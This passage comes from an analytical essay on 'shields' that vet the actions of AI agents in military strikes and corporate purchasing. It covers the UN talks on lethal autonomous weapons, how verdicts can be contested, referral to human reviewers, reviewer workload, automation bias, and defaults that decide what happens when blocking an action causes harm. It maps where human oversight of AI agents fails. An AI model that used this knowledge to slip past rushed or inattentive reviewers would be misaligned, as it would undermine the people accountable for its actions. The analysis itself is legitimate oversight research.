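Suppose a commander decides at dawn that destroying a tank justifies at most two civilian deaths, and destroying an empty truck justifies none. These limits leave the valuation to a person and are far easier to audit than a score from a learned model. But they reflect what a tank was worth at dawn. If the enemy's tanks have run out of fuel by noon and can't move, two deaths may be excessive, and the software will still allow them. If the limits expired after six hours, somebody would at least have to reconsider them. The ICRC would still object unless the commander had also assessed the possible strikes.

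### Talks at the United Nations

States have been trying to agree on such questions under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty restricting particular kinds of weapon. Its members decide by consensus, so any one can block an agreement. By December 2025, a group of governmental experts had provisionally agreed on much of a draft. The draft, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control".

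The draft covered most of the decisions that people group under that phrase. It asked states to have a human assess the legal obligations, and to limit the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements. A weapon was not to significantly change its own mission parameters without human intervention, including through machine learning during the mission. States were also to review later modifications that significantly affected how a weapon selected targets. The draft added that responsibility "cannot be transferred to machines". It used "should" for most of the practical measures and left open whether it would ever become a treaty.

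In August, ICRC (2026) urged states to preserve the elements of a later draft as a baseline. The United States and Russia forced the removal of several of its safeguards, including a requirement that humans review targets selected by AI, according to a Washington Post report relayed in IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026). 谭 adds that the deletions included requirements that the weapons operate predictably and reliably. The two countries each had about ten lawyers at the last day of talks, and smaller delegations struggled to keep up with the changes.

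The experts adopted their report by consensus on 4 September, but states still disagreed about much of its meaning. The group's chair explained, at a meeting transcribed in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, that the report still requires control and human judgement. At the same meeting, Russia maintained that each state should choose its own forms of control. Türkiye read the report more narrowly, stating in another United Nations transcript that the references to control and judgement create no new legal standard and don't require constant direct control.

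When the full conference met in November, seven countries had proposed negotiations on rules to prevent or limit killing by machines without human control. On 21 November the conference agreed only to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, without committing itself to binding rules (ABC News, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*, 2026). The verb had been "negotiate" until Russia refused it, according to Løvold (*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, 2026). A reference to "prohibitions and restrictions" disappeared the same night. Løvold works for an advocacy group that wants a treaty, but Løvold's account of the outcome matches the news agency's. For now, existing law and national policy determine how much of the judgement about an attack an army may leave to software.

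### Disputing a verdict

Even if the right people chose a predicate, it can give the wrong answer in a particular case, and the person affected may want to contest it. In *The Rule of Law and the Importance of Procedure* (2011), the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron treats the opportunity to argue as part of what law is. He holds that applying a norm to a person differs from deciding what to do about a dangerous animal or a ruined house, because a person has a point of view and can offer an explanation. Hearings and argument before an impartial tribunal are therefore central to his account of the rule of law. Mireille Hildebrandt's COHUBICOL project extends this point to software, holding that norms are not law if nobody can contest them before a court.

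A shield that blocks an action can close off one way of taking a dispute to court, but it usually leaves another. A driver who thinks a traffic ban is invalid can break it, receive a fine and challenge the fine in court. If a shield keeps the car from breaking the ban, there is no fine to challenge. But a supplier whose payment a shield has blocked can still sue for the price, and the court will decide whether the company owes the money, whatever value the shield gave to "business need". The right to sue is of little use if the company never discloses that the payment was blocked, or if the supplier goes bankrupt before the hearing.

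Approvals can be much harder to contest than blocks. If a shield approves an unlawful strike, the people killed can't contest the approval, and their relatives will rarely find a court that can hear a claim against the army. An investigation may establish what went wrong, but it can't undo the strike. No army will hear its target's side before attacking, so the nearest substitute is an officer assigned to argue against the strike, with the standing to be heard.

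For less drastic actions, a company can keep the dispute open with modest effort. It can tell the supplier about the refusal, identify the rule and the facts behind it, and provide a person who has the power to reverse it. The person needs that power because an appeal to someone who can only repeat the shield's verdict is of little use.

### Referring a case to a person

A referral puts the dispute before a person while the action is still pending. The *référé législatif* showed that referral can fail badly when the only body entitled to answer is slow, remote and divided. A shield has to refer its cases to someone who is available and has the authority to answer.

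A shield might refer a case to a person when earlier decisions don't cover it, when two of those decisions conflict, or when the description contains a fact that isn't on the list of factors. A low confidence score should not be the only trigger, because a judge model can be confident about a question that nobody has settled. All of these triggers may miss a case like Fuller's memorial truck, which fits the predicate perfectly. To find such cases, a designer can also send people a random sample of ordinary verdicts, including blocks.

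To decide the microscope case, the director needs to see the plain facts, including the spare in the cupboard. She also needs to see the laptop and printer decisions and why neither settles the matter. If the software makes a recommendation, she should probably see it only after entering her own answer. Otherwise the company can't tell whether she decided the case or agreed with a suggestion.

The record should include the reviewer's reason, because it can settle later cases that her verdict alone would not. It should also include the version of the specification, the facts as she saw them, and the time she took. The time matters because a reviewer who approves 200 cases in half an hour spends an average of nine seconds on each and exercises hardly any judgement, even though she signs every one.

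### The load

Suppose an agent proposes 10,000 actions a day, and the shield refers 2% of them to people. At five minutes each, those 200 referrals take nearly 17 hours to review.

| Share referred | Referrals a day | Review time at five minutes each |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 50 | 4.2 hours |
| 2% | 200 | 16.7 hours |
| 10% | 1,000 | 83.3 hours |

Three people who each review for six hours a day could handle the 200 cases if the cases arrived evenly. If half of them instead arrive at a steady rate between nine and eleven in the morning, the reviewers can decide only 72 of those 100 by eleven, and the last of the remaining 28 will wait about another 47 minutes. That delay is tolerable for an office furniture order but makes human review useless for a car at a junction.

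Checking a random 0.5% of the other 9,800 verdicts would add 49 cases, or another four hours, to the load. If 1% of those 9,800 verdicts were wrong, the sample would contain about one error every two days. Random sampling is a slow way to find any particular mistake, but it may be the only way to find a kind that triggers no referral or complaint.

A company with one reviewer working eight hours has 2 minutes and 24 seconds for each of the 200 cases. It could reduce the number of separate decisions by grouping cases that raise the same question. For example, one decision on whether computing credits count as payments might resolve 30 referrals. Raising the threshold for referral would also shorten the queue, but the shield would then silently handle more of the cases that people were supposed to decide.

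### How well people review

Adding a reviewer helps only if the reviewer catches mistakes. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch et al., 2023), 27 radiologists classified 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system, some of which were deliberately wrong. The very experienced radiologists classified 82% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. Among inexperienced radiologists, accuracy fell from 80% to 20%.

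Suppose a shield's recommendations are wrong in 20 of the 200 daily referrals. If the reviewers rejected wrong recommendations as often as the most experienced radiologists did, they would accept about 11 of the 20. Reviewing purchases differs from reading mammograms, so the true figure could be higher or lower, but a company has no reason to assume it is zero.

People also watch less carefully when they expect a machine to alert them. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had students monitor instruments in a simulated flying task. Some had an automated aid that occasionally failed to report an event. These students responded correctly to 59% of the events the aid missed, compared with 97% for students who had the same instruments and no aid. An officer who relies on a shield to refer every doubtful target may pay less attention to the targets it doesn't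 refer.

Reviewers who readily overrule the software don't necessarily make better decisions. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studied judges who could override an algorithm's bail recommendations. When they did, 90% of the judges performed worse than the algorithm would have, and most of their overrides were no better than random. The other 10% did better than the algorithm. Who does the reviewing evidently matters a great deal, but a requirement for "human review" doesn't distinguish between the two groups.

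The GGE on LAWS draft asked states to prevent and mitigate automation bias "as much as possible", without specifying how. A company could test for this bias by adding ten settled cases a day to the review queue, with deliberately wrong recommendations, and counting how many the reviewers correct. The ten cases take 50 minutes of their time. The test can't measure accuracy on unsettled cases, which have no correct answer to compare with, but a reviewer who accepts obvious mistakes probably isn't thinking hard about difficult cases.

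This evidence mostly weakens the argument from present competence. A reviewer may also be there to supply authority or to answer for the outcome, so the evidence doesn't show that software should take over. But a reviewer who approves everything provides neither authority nor accountability, so an army that keeps an officer in the process for moral reasons has as much reason to worry about rushed review as one that wants the officer to catch errors.

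### When blocking does harm

While a case waits for review, the cautious choice is usually for the shield to block a proposed purchase or strike. Delaying the purchase of a microscope does little harm, and an army that lets a doubtful target escape has not broken the rule of distinction. But blocking could itself break the law of war when that law requires the action, such as caring for the wounded or, as Bruun and colleagues note, calling off an attack that turns out to be unlawful.

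Suppose a missile is 40 seconds from a bridge when a school bus drives onto it. The agent proposes diverting the missile to a nearby field, where there is a shed that may have someone inside. The shield can't determine whether this is lawful, so it blocks the diversion until an officer reviews it. The review would take five minutes, so the missile hits the bus before the officer answers. The shield treats diverting the missile as an action that needs approval, but it doesn't treat leaving the missile on course as an action, even though that also kills people.

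A default therefore has to take account of what will happen if the proposed action doesn't take place:

| Proposed action | If the shield blocks it during review | Possible default |
|---|---|---|
| Buy a microscope | Work is delayed | Block |
| Repair a freezer that holds vaccines | The vaccines spoil after four hours | Block for one hour, then alert a second reviewer |
| Strike a van that may carry soldiers | The van may escape | Block |
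| Send a rescue vehicle to the wounded | The wounded may die | Allow |
| Divert a missile from a school bus | The missile hits the bus | Allow |

The deadline for review also has to fit the action. The freezer case leaves time for a second reviewer, who must be able to approve the repair alone. If neither reviewer answers within four hours and the repair is still waiting for approval, the vaccines are lost, just as they would be if someone had refused it. The company therefore has to decide in advance whether the repair should go ahead if nobody answers.

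A general rule allowing any action that prevents harm would be too broad. An agent could describe almost any attack as protective, since destroying a mortar crew may save the people the crew would have shelled. A safer exception covers only a short list of actions that use no new force, such as calling off a strike, sending medical help or warning civilians. Diverting the missile is a less clear fit because it may kill somebody in the shed. An officer whose procedure takes five minutes can't weigh that risk in 40 seconds, so whoever writes the default has to weigh it before launch.
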